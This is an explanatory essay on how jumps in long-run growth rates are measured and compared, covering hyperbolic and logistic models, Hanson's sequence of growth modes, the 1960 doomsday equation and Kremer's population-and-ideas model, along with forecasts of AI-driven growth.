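# Measuring and Comparing Growth-Rate Jumps in Cosmic, Biological and Human History

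## What a growth-rate discontinuity is

A growth-rate discontinuity is a lasting change in how fast a quantity grows that happens in much less time than the quantity had been taking to double. Human history has two standard candidates: the start of farming, about 10,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution. Some writers add much older ones, such as the appearance of the first animals, and many discuss a future one in which machines take over most of the work of research and production. Whether these events belong in the same category depends first on whether they can all be measured on a single scale.

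The usual scale is the growth rate, the proportional change of a quantity per unit of time, such as 3% a year. Because a proportion doesn't depend on whether the quantity is measured in dollars, heads or grams, people can compare the growth of a foraging population with that of an industrial economy. The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, which is the same information in a form that is easier to picture. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The World’s Population Hasn’t Grown Exponentially for at Least Half a Century* gives a rule of thumb that the doubling time is roughly 72 divided by the percentage rate, so a quantity growing 2% a year doubles about every 36 years. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, estimates in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that world output doubled about every 900 years under farming and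 doubles about every 15 years now. Dividing 900 by 15 gives the size of the jump, a 60-fold increase in the growth rate.

The scale works only for quantities where "twice as much" makes sense. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, but they give different growth rates for the same progress. Head counts and sums of money mostly avoid this problem, though intelligence and complexity may not.

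### Level jumps, rate changes and infinities

A level jump changes the size of a quantity but not its later growth rate. For example, an economy growing at 1% a year might receive a windfall that raises its output by half overnight, then go on growing at 1%. In a growth-rate jump, the same economy would get no windfall, but its growth would rise to 2% a year and stay there. The windfall economy would be ahead for the first 41 years. After a century, though, it would have grown about fourfold and the faster-growing economy about sevenfold, and the gap would keep widening.

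The Black Death produced something close to a real level jump. As Scott Alexander recounts in Slate Star Codex's *1960*, the survivors had more land each, so income per head rose, but in southern Europe the population then recovered and the gain disappeared. The episode did not change the long-run growth rate. A level jump is easy to mistake for a rate change while it is under way, though. If the 50% windfall arrives over twenty years, the economy grows at about 3% a year during that time, and we can tell which kind of change it was only from the decades that follow.

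A mathematical singularity, by contrast, is the date at which a fitted curve goes to infinity. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, distinguish it from two milder possibilities. In the first, the growth rate rises once and stays higher, as they think it did when the Industrial Revolution lifted the global rate from near zero to something over 2% a year. In the second, growth keeps accelerating forever, but output never becomes infinite. In a singularity, growth accelerates so quickly that output becomes infinite at a finite date. They note that basic physics forbids both infinite output and eternal exponential growth, and treat these paths as benchmarks that an economy might resemble until land or energy runs short. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also rules out infinite output but allows for a strong acceleration.

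Growth can be very fast without involving a singularity of this sort. Computing capacity that doubles every 18 months, the common statement of Moore's law, grows at about 60% a year. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* points out that a literal singularity needs growth faster than any exponential.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

One equation covers steady growth and the runaway kind. David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses it in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020):

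growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the quantity, s is a constant that sets the pace, and B is the scale exponent, which governs how strongly size feeds back into growth. If B is zero, size has no effect and the growth rate is simply s. The solution is exponential growth:

y = y₀ × e^(st)

where y₀ is the starting size and t the time since the start. US growth has behaved roughly like this, since its rate has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, according to the economist Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*.

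If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, and the solution is hyperbolic growth:

y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks to zero at t = y₀^(−B) / (sB), and at that date y is infinite.

For example, suppose B = 1 and a quantity starts out growing at 0.5% a year. At a constant 0.5% it would take 139 years to double, but its growth rate rises as it grows, so the first doubling takes 100 years. The quantity is now twice as large and grows at 1% a year, so the next doubling takes 50 years, and the one after that takes 25. The sum 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … approaches 200, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. Ord describes a toy model of machine-driven progress, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1985, that uses the same arithmetic. If computers do the research that speeds up computers, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one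 year and the one after that takes half a year, so the series ends at year four.

The historical record looks a little like this until about 1975. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. Exact halving from 1,000 would give 1,000, 500, 250, 125, 63, 31, 16 and 8. But the next doubling, which ended in 1995, took 20 years instead of the four that halving would require, and the one after it has taken even longer instead of two.

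In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman objects that rejecting B = 1 settles little, because the curve still reaches infinity in finite time for any B above zero. His own estimate, from world output since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55. With that exponent, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, so a series that begins with a 100-year doubling ends after about 315 years, compared with 200 years when B = 1.

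However, a rising growth rate does not by itself prove that a curve has a singularity. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continues indefinitely, the quantity outgrows every exponential but is still finite at every date. He also argues that a process that improves in discrete rounds can reach infinity only if the rounds shrink towards zero length quickly enough, which he thinks is very unlikely in practice. The power-law equation cannot represent such cases because all of its faster-than-exponential growth is hyperbolic.

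The equation also shows why a discontinuity has to be quick relative to the earlier doubling time. Smooth hyperbolic growth raises the growth rate without limit too, and at any point on the curve, the time left before infinity is 1.44/B times the current doubling time. Growth can therefore speed up sixtyfold without a jump in about 1.4 doubling times if B is 1, or about 2.6 if B is 0.55. Hanson allows the Industrial Revolution a few centuries, which is much less time than that if the earlier doubling time is 900 years, but not if it is 200 years, as for the doubling that ends in 1765 on Christiano's list. Whether the Industrial Revolution counts as a discontinuity therefore depends largely on whether growth was steady before it.

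The logistic curve is for growth that runs into a ceiling:

growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)

where K is the ceiling and r the rate when y is small. At first the curve is almost exactly exponential. The yearly increase gets larger until y reaches half of K, the inflection point, and smaller after that. The growth rate has been falling the whole time, and at the inflection point it is already down to half of r. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), applies the curve to knowledge: if the universe holds a finite number of useful facts, each becomes harder to find as the stock runs down.

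### What the choice of axes does

Exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart by eye on linear axes, since both look flat for a long time and then shoot up. The difference is visible on semi-log axes, where time is evenly spaced and each tenfold increase in size takes up the same height. Semi-log axes also distinguish a level jump, which appears as a step between two parallel lines, from a lasting rate change, which appears as a bend.

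| Curve | Plain axes | Semi-log axes | Log-log axes, with time as years left before an end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Steepening sweep | Straight line | Rises, then levels off near the end date |
| Hyperbolic | Long flat stretch, then almost vertical | Bends upwards and becomes vertical at a finite date | Straight line, if the end date is the date of infinity |
| Logistic | S-shape | Straight at first, then flattens under the ceiling | Levels off near the end date |

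Log-log axes stretch time as well. A logarithm needs a positive number, and calendar time has no natural zero, so the person drawing the chart has to pick an end date and count years back from it. The choice of end date changes the shape of the curve. The example above, which reaches infinity after 200 years, plots as a straight line if the end date is year 200. If the end date is year 190, the curve flattens towards the right, and if it is year 210, the curve turns upwards and goes vertical before the chart ends. In *World Population Growth*, a mathematics exercise by Smith and Moore, students try different end dates until the population plot is as straight as they can make it.

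In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman plots one series of gross world product, the estimated value of everything produced in the world in a year, on all three kinds of axes. On linear axes, the series is nearly flat for most of history and then rises steeply. On semi-log axes it still bends upwards, so a single exponential fits it badly. On log-log axes, with time measured in years before 2047, it is close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to what he calls "gentle ripples". He chose 2047 because it is the median date at which output becomes infinite in a model he had fitted to the same figures. That choice is defensible, but it means the straightness of the line is not separate evidence for the model. The log-log axes also make the series look smoother. They give the 9,000 years between 10,000 and 1,000 years before 2047 the same width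 as the 90 years between 100 and 10, so a transition that lasted a few thousand years in the distant past takes up very little of the plot.

The end date has caused at least one public dispute. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a log-log chart on which the gaps between major events shrink steadily towards the present. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that epoch-making inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil answered that the line could not be extended, because a logarithmic time axis cannot run into the future, and that the chart could show only that change had sped up in the past. In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium), Kevin Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found a singularity due that year.

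Kelly's objection is a good one against any chart that counts back from the day someone drew it, but it is weaker when the date comes from the data. If someone had plotted the 200-year example in year 100, counting back from that year, the curve would have levelled off instead of pointing to year 100.

### Meanings of "singularity"

People were applying the mathematical term "singularity" to history by 1958, when Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Sandberg counts nine meanings of the term in later writing. One is infinite progress in finite time, which he finds few if any people consider plausible.

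The statistician I. J. Good proposed the version most closely tied to AI. In 1965 he argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an intelligence explosion differs from a general economic speed-up. His example is a model of Hanson's in which software copies of human brains do the work. The economy in that model doubles every few months, though no mind in it has to be smarter than an existing person.

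Kurzweil uses "singularity" more loosely. In his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly see, and says that infinity is irrelevant. In his account, the underlying growth is smooth and exponential, but the degree to which it transforms human life changes. The entry on the discussion site LessWrong places him in an "accelerating change" school and credits the event-horizon idea to the novelist Vernor Vinge.

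Hanson defines a singularity as a sudden switch to much faster growth, completed in less time than the economy previously took to double. This is a growth-rate discontinuity, and the definition extends the hypothesis beyond AI because it does not refer to any particular technology. Farming and industry can qualify by the same criteria as thinking machines, and anyone with a long enough series of figures can check whether they do.

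In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012), the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson applies the word "singularity" to any major evolutionary milestone. He sees many since the big bang and ranks them by the energy flowing through each unit of mass. He expects the coming technological singularity to be neither more nor less significant than many of the others. A milestone in his sense need not involve a change in any growth rate, so a list of such milestones cannot confirm or refute Hanson's pattern.

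### Four readings of the record

Hanson and his followers hold that growth was roughly steady within each era and switched abruptly between eras, which on semi-log axes would give a chain of straight segments, each steeper than the last. Others, from a 1960 population equation to Roodman, see a single feedback between size and growth that produces one upward-bending curve, on which farming and industry are fluctuations. A third group thinks the acceleration is already over, either because history is following a logistic curve or because the population growth that had driven it has slowed. A fourth group accepts one well-documented break, the Industrial Revolution, but finds too little evidence that it belongs to any series. Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, thinks this break may plausibly have been a "phase transition".

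## The view that history jumped between steady growth rates

Most of the case for steady eras comes from one paper, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). Hanson fits curves to two million years of world output and finds three "growth modes", his term for long periods in which one process sets a roughly constant growth rate. He calls them hunting, farming and industry. In the fit he prefers, output grew about 250 times as fast during the farming mode as during the hunting mode, and about 140 times as fast during the industry mode as during the farming mode.

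Hanson's numbers changed as he revised the paper. In June 1998, in a mailing-list post called *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The paper's first version is dated that September. In March 2000 he announced a revision under the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, and three weeks later he posted a "substantially revised" version with newer estimates of prehistoric population. He revised it again in May and October 2000. The fits, dates and forecasts below come from the May version.

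### Fifty-four estimates of world output

The series has 54 points. The economic historian Brad De Long built most of it by turning old population estimates into estimates of output. Hanson replaced De Long's figures for the period before 10,000 BCE with two newer estimates, about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BCE and about half a million in 750,000 BCE. The unit is one person living at subsistence, so output is close to population for most of the series.

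The early points are consistent with steady growth. To grow from 10,000 people to half a million in 1.25 million years, the population would have to double about every 221,000 years. To grow from there to 4 million, Hanson's figure for the eve of farming, it would have to double about every 247,000 years. But three points cannot show how the population changed between them, and John Hawks and colleagues, whose genetic evidence Hanson used, had concluded only that they could not reject exponential growth.

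### Adding exponentials together

The simpler of his two models adds up several exponentials, one for each mode:

output = A₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Here t is time, each A is the size of a mode at time zero, and each D is that mode's doubling time. A fast-growing term can be present from the start but too small to notice. Once it overtakes the others, the whole sum grows at its rate. Hanson picked the values that gave the smallest squared errors in the logarithm of output.

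The four-term sum had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. Hanson attributed most of the four-term sum's remaining error to fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which it leaves out. He does not say whether these percentages refer to output itself or to its logarithm, so they are more useful for ranking the curves than for judging how accurate any of them is. Part of the four-term sum's better fit must also come from having eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three. In his comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman complained that hardly anyone in this debate measures quality of fit systematically, and he included Hanson in that criticism.

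The model's fourth term, with a doubling time of 58 years, fills the gap between farming and industry, but Hanson had no natural interpretation for it. In a plain sum, the growth rate always completes the middle 80% of its rise in about 6.3 doublings of the faster mode. If industry doubles every 15 years, the Industrial Revolution should therefore have been nearly complete within a century. It took longer, so a sum of only three terms fits visibly worse.

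### Sharp and gradual transitions

His second model lets the speed of each transition vary. It uses a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists normally use to combine inputs, such as labour and machines, that can partly replace each other:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a is the CES power. If a is 1, this is the plain sum again. If a is very large, output is the larger of the two, and the switch is instant. As a falls towards zero, the switch slows without limit.

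The growth rate of the combination is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with weights proportional to x^a and y^a. Suppose the new mode is a tenth of the size of the old one. If a is 1, the new mode has 9% of the weight. If a is 2.4, Hanson's estimate for the start of farming, it has only 0.4%, so it hardly affects growth until it has nearly caught up, and then it quickly becomes dominant. If a is 0.094, his estimate for the start of industry, it already has 45%, so it raises growth long before it catches up, and the transition takes a long time to finish.

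| Growth mode | Doubling time, four-term sum | Became largest, four-term sum | Doubling time, CES | Became largest, CES | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | not estimated |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

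The CES fit has an average error of 1.7%. It has as many adjustable numbers as the four-term sum. Its total squared error is only modestly smaller, by 8.5%, but it doesn't need the unexplained term.

A power above 1 means the two modes mostly replaced each other. Hanson finds this plausible for farming and hunting, which competed for the same land and labour. A power below 1 means each mode made the other more valuable. For example, better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology often improved farming.

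The powers also show how long each transition took. The middle 80% of the rise in growth took about 2,400 years for farming, or roughly 1% of the hunting economy's doubling time. For industry it takes about 430 years, from around 1806 to 2234, which is nearly half of farming's 909-year doubling time. Both transitions therefore count as jumps by Hanson's definition. The start of farming qualifies by a much wider margin than the Industrial Revolution, although the evidence for it is much weaker.

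The 6.3-year doubling time is much shorter than the roughly 15 years that world output was taking to double when Hanson wrote. He explains the gap by saying that the world was still in the middle of the transition. The weights are consistent with this, giving a doubling time of about 97 years in 1750 and 14 years in 2000. But they also imply that growth rose from about 3.7% a year in 1950 to about 5% in 2003, whereas Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article describes growth over those years as relatively steady and treats 15 years as the doubling time of the industrial era. This casts some doubt on the 6.3-year figure, which is the starting point for his most dramatic forecast.

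### A fast sector inside a slow economy

Many things, such as a new industry or a new city, grow faster than the economy for a while. Hanson argues that they rarely change the overall growth rate because they almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Very occasionally, a fast-growing process changes the rest of the economy enough to keep growing fast. The economy then consists of an old sector and a faster-growing new one. As the new sector comes to dominate, the overall growth rate jumps, even though neither sector has sped up.

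Farming fits this description fairly well. Populations that lived on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown exponentially for several millennia before 5000 BCE, when the jump appears in world output.

Hanson looked for the equivalent for industry among things that were already doubling every 6 to 15 years while the economy as a whole grew slowly. His best candidate is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. He suggests that the new mode may have been the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, whereas earlier modes had spread seeds and tools from place to place. He says the coincidence in doubling times supports this only weakly. There were also so many possible candidates that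 at least one was likely to match.

The two-sector picture is harder to apply to the CES fit. When the old and new modes are the same size, the formula makes their combined output about 1,600 times as large as either would produce alone, so they cannot be sectors whose outputs add up. The fit also implies that the two modes reach equal size in 2020. Hanson accepts that much of the non-farming economy of his day would then belong to the old mode, and he treats this as a reason not to equate the two modes literally with farming and industry.

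The simplest explanation he offers for why faster growth did not start earlier is that a faster mode of growth cannot work until the economy is large, dense or advanced enough. Alternatively, a larger economy may just produce more attempts to find such a mode. When he plots growth rates against the size of the economy instead of against time, the result looks roughly like a staircase, which is what a series of such thresholds would produce.

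*The Third Great Transition* (2026), by the economist Oded Galor, offers a more recent threshold theory, in which stable growth can conceal an approaching break comparable to the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. In his model, diminishing returns keep productivity growth steady while AI grows more capable, approaching the level at which it can innovate without people. Past that level, the economy moves either to a much higher steady growth rate or to growth that accelerates forever. Growth figures would not reveal this break in advance, whereas if Hanson is right, an observer might spot the next mode early as a small sector with an unusually short doubling time.

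### Why so few innovations qualify

Hanson does not count fire, writing, computers or plastics as jumps in growth rate, because they changed how people lived without lastingly changing the growth rate of the whole economy. In a 2008 article, he explains this by diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a huge improvement to one part makes the tractor only slightly better. The world economy has far more parts than any machine, so its growth should be even smoother.

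Suppose a sector makes up 10% of the economy and a new technology makes everything it produces free. If people keep buying goods in the same proportions, the freed resources raise total output once, by about 11%, which is a level jump. Hanson makes this kind of argument about advanced nanotechnology, which he thinks would do little more than cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was then less than 10% of US output.

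He makes an exception for human labour. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and nearly every activity needs people. He therefore expects the next mode to come from machines that can do most human mental work, possibly software copies of individual brains. Factories could produce such workers much faster than families can raise and educate children. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that without that delay, an economy of brain copies could double roughly every month.

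Hanson's other work from the period gives a range of speeds. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) describes a slow mode, in which people's impatience limits returns on investment, and a fast mode, in which the only limit is the world's wealth. A reader's comment on Hanson's blog quotes another of his papers, in which machine intelligence raises growth from 4.3% to 45% a year, so that output doubles every 18 months. This tenfold speed-up is much smaller than the two historical ones.

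Someone can accept the three eras without believing that growth was steady within each. The writer Jason Crawford, in Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, also sees only three basic modes of production in history. But he attributes the acceleration to growth improving its own mechanisms, and thinks the process looks smooth over thousands of years.

### How he forecasts the next mode

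Hanson assumes that the number of times the doubling time halves at each transition and the amount of growth before the next mode takes over are drawn from distributions that stay the same over time. Under that assumption, past transitions provide a sample of what to expect.

In the CES fit, the doubling time halved 7.9 times between hunting and farming and 7.2 times between farming and industry. Hanson adds a third value, 7.3, for the change from animal brain growth to human hunting. Halving the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, that many times gives 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks respectively. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow almost seven million-fold in a year.

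The forecast is much less precise if we use the four-term sum, which fits the data nearly as well. Its 58-year term splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller speed-ups, one of 3.9 halvings of the doubling time and one of 1.9. If the next transition resembles one of those, the new doubling time is one year or four years. If it resembles one of the older transitions, the doubling time is about three to five weeks. The two-week forecast therefore depends on counting the Industrial Revolution as a single jump.

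The possible dates vary even more, because there are several ways to count growth:

| What stays similar across modes | Dates based on earlier human modes | Date based on brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in world output, four-term sum | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| Growth in world output, CES | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| Doublings of the mode itself while it is largest, CES | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

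The 2067 date is easy to reproduce. Farming doubled about 7.6 times while it was the largest mode. If industry doubles as many times from 2020, once every 6.3 years, it lasts about 48 years. Three of the dates had already passed when Hanson wrote, and the method gives no reason to prefer one row of the table over the others.

Hanson tested the models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. World output grew by a factor of 37, compared with forecasts of 35 from the four-term sum and only 22 from the CES version. The CES forecast was low mainly because its estimated transition date was about 2060 instead of 2020, though its estimate of the new doubling time, 6.4 years, hardly differed. Hanson concluded that the estimates of timing were less reliable than those of growth rates.

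But industry was already well under way by 1900, so this test shows only that the curves could extend a mode that had begun. A harder test is to apply the rule to the farming era, ignoring industry. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by about 246, the speed-up from hunting to farming, gives a next doubling time of 3.7 years. Using the older speed-up from brains to hunting gives just under 6 years. The second prediction is close to the fitted 6.3 years, and both are within a factor of about four of the observed 15. The rule is far off on timing, though, because industry would have become the largest mode only after the year 3200 if farming had lasted for as many doublings as hunting.

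In Hanson's example, a transition first becomes noticeable in 2041, when growth is only 6% above its previous rate. If the new mode has a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and takes over as gradually as industry did, then by 2047 the economy will have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He doubts that many more modes could follow. Even in a "slow" mode with a two-year doubling time, the economy would double twenty times in 40 years, and he expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

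In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, he used rounder numbers, with a 250-fold speed-up for farming and a 60-fold one for industry. The article says that after a similar jump the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But today's doubling time of 15 years is 783 weeks, and dividing that by 60 and by 250 gives 13 weeks and 3 weeks. Getting a week to a month requires a starting doubling time of about 6 years, as in the CES fit, which gives roughly 1 to 5 weeks. The article seems to combine that 6-year doubling time with a 60-fold speed-up that is correct only for a 15-year one. A consistent calculation gives 3 to 13 weeks from the observed growth rate, or about 1 to 2 weeks from the CES fit.

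Hanson also says at the start of the article that he expects a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He wrote on his blog that this was a bit too bold. His last draft had said only that there "may" be another break, and that it might be just as dramatic as the earlier two.

### Two speed-ups are a small sample

Human history includes only two speed-ups, too few to reveal much about a distribution. Even if Hanson is right that transitions are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the chance that a third draw falls between the first two is only one in three. Adding the brain era raises the chance that the next draw falls within the observed range to one in two. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is therefore as likely to be wrong as right, even before we allow for errors in the data or the possibility that there is no next mode.

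Hanson answered in 2008 that we would be fools to be confident that every pattern will continue, but that it is also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". Earlier transitions are among the few concrete guides to what another might look like. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and other theories of machine progress rest on assumptions about machines that did not exist when the theories were proposed, whereas the transitions to farming and industry did happen. This is a reasonable case for giving the pattern some weight, though it doesn't establish how much. It supports the claim that growth could again speed up a great deal far better than it supports any particular doubling time in weeks.

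In the May 2000 text, Hanson finds it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change is likely within a century, if one accepts the model and the similarity between transitions. In another abstract of the paper, probably from the October revision, he writes more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear within the next century, with a doubling time of days.

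*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) criticizes the method itself, asking what rule determines when we may extrapolate from economic eras. Its example is a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. To predict the effects, we would first work out what the explosion does, and only then decide whether economic trends were relevant. Nobody would start from the fact that past economic transitions took centuries. In the comments, someone who is evidently Hanson replies that the critic calls his estimates arbitrary but offers no other basis for estimating the rates.

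Both have a point, since a trend cannot rule out an event with a different cause, but a critic who proposes a different growth rate needs a basis for it. Hanson's own account suggests one, since a new growth mode should already exist as a small sector growing at roughly its eventual rate. In 2000 he gave the example of computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he adds that a fully automated factory could double in a few months. Both examples suggest a future doubling time of months or years, not two weeks.

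He is also more cautious about the overall forecast in that 2023 essay. If past trends continue, he writes, the world economy will probably enter a transition within the next few centuries. It would last about a decade, after which output might double every few months or faster. He still considers AI the most likely cause, and thinks another transition could follow within a year or two. The decade is consistent with his older model, in which the middle 80% of the rise would take about 11 years if the new doubling time were two months and the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution.

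On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, a speaker said Hanson extrapolated from the small share of the economy that AI has automated so far, which suggests that full automation is centuries away. This account is second-hand, and counting automated work is a different method from counting doublings. Still, the estimate fits the longer horizon of the 2023 essay better than the 50 years Hanson gave in 1998.

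Economists who expect a great deal from AI mostly discuss much smaller changes. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so they do not contradict Hanson's later dates. But Hanson's preferred fit has a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year, which implies that the industrial mode will bring double-digit growth once it is complete, without any further jump.

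## The view that growth has accelerated continuously

If growth speeds up as the population or the economy gets larger, separate growth modes are not needed to explain the historical record. The same feedback can produce slow growth among a few million foragers and fast growth among billions of farmers and factory workers. Three engineers proposed an equation of this kind for population in 1960. Economists later proposed a mechanism for it and, more recently, extended it to allow for plagues and other accidents.

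### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday* (1960), by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, begins with a population whose members have fixed chances of giving birth and dying. Such a population grows exponentially. Roodman points out that this requires no contact between its members, because two populations that each grow at 2% a year still grow at 2% when counted together. Biologists usually add crowding, which gives a logistic curve that fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

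The three engineers thought people were different because they communicate. Animals that cannot communicate well compete with each other, whereas people can cooperate until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition should play this game better, so the growth rate should rise with numbers:

growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth again, with N for the number of people, a for the constant that sets the pace and 1/k for the scale exponent B. Its solution can be written as

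N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite.

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted the curve by least squares. This gave k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87, with an average error of about 7%. B is therefore 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. The growth rate also equals 0.99 divided by the number of years left until t₀, which is 1% a year when 99 years remain and 2% when about 50 remain.

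The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November. The margin of error was 5.5 years, so naming Friday 13 November 2026 was a joke. The date was also von Foerster's birthday, according to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025). The day has now passed, and population growth had stopped following the curve decades earlier.

As evidence that the equation described more than recent growth, von Foerster and colleagues reported how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date with it, using the evidence of their own times. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years of the right date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. They also ran the curve backwards, which gives about 200,000 people a million years ago. That figure is not absurd, but the curve also puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.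 They accepted that the equation must fail in the distant past, when the assumption that everyone can communicate stops making sense.

They did not expect a famine, because technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and they thought it would do so for at least three more. They joked that our descendants would be "squeezed to death" instead. They proposed reducing the average family to slightly more than two children.

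*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) lists the criticisms that followed, including that the equation had no model behind it and was suspiciously simple. Later fits gave k between 0.7 and 1, or B between 1 and about 1.4.

Yakovenko raises the more serious problem that early population figures follow a different curve from later ones. He plots one divided by the population against time, which turns a hyperbola with B = 1 into a straight line that falls to zero at the date of infinity, without having to pick an end date first. With figures up to 2023, the line is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000 and points to 2030, close to the 1960 result. Much earlier, from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. It then accelerated gently on a path that would have reached infinity only in 3130. Around 1693, the number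 of people added each year quadrupled.

Yakovenko's figures imply that someone extrapolating in 1700 would have missed the date predicted by the 1960 fit by about 1,100 years, ten times the error that the engineers gave for a prediction by Elizabeth I a century earlier. He attributes the change to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the heavy use of fossil fuels. If he is right, the hyperbola describes about three centuries of growth, and the 1960 fit is not enough to support a simple law covering all of human history.

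### More people, more ideas, more food

The idea of a coalition against nature leaves out how a larger population grows faster. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, filled in the steps, building on a model by the demographer Ronald Lee. He began with production on a fixed amount of land:

output = A × p^α

Here A is the level of technology and p is the population. The power α is below 1 because each additional worker has less land to work with. Output per person is therefore A × p^(α−1), which falls as the population grows and rises as technology improves.

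The next step comes from Thomas Malthus. When income per person is above some level, ȳ, more children survive and the population grows until income is back at ȳ. When income is below that level, the population shrinks. The population that a given technology can support is therefore

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer's upper estimate of land's share of income is about a third, which makes α two-thirds and the exponent in this equation 3. A 1% improvement in technology then eventually supports 3% more people at the same income per person.

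The last step is about invention. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An idea also costs the same to discover whether a hundred people use it or a hundred million. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of A = g × p

where g is research productivity per person. Since the population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, we get

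growth rate of p = (g/(1−α)) × p

This is the 1960 equation with B = 1, but each constant now has an economic meaning. The equation applies to groups of people who can eventually learn from each other, not to separate countries within such a group. For example, Belgium could use technology from everywhere, so it could be much richer than Zaire despite having fewer people.

The invention step is the most doubtful. It implies that a million people raise technology by the same percentage each year whether they are improving stone tools or jet engines. Charles Jones had already objected to this in 1992, and Kremer tested what happens if each discovery adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Population growth is then proportional to p^α, or roughly p^(2/3). Harder discoveries therefore lower B from 1 to about two-thirds, but growth still accelerates towards infinity because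 a larger population makes up for the lower productivity of each inventor.

He also considered whether technology might accelerate independently of population. To match the historical figures, each doubling of technology would have to multiply its growth rate by about eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

### Kremer's tests

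Kremer's data run from 1,000,000 BCE to 1990 in 37 periods, the longest lasting 700,000 years and the shortest ten. For each period, he compared the average population growth rate with the population at the start. The fitted line rose by about 0.52 percentage points a year for each additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.03, whereas a constant growth rate would have given a flat line. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as his model requires, and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

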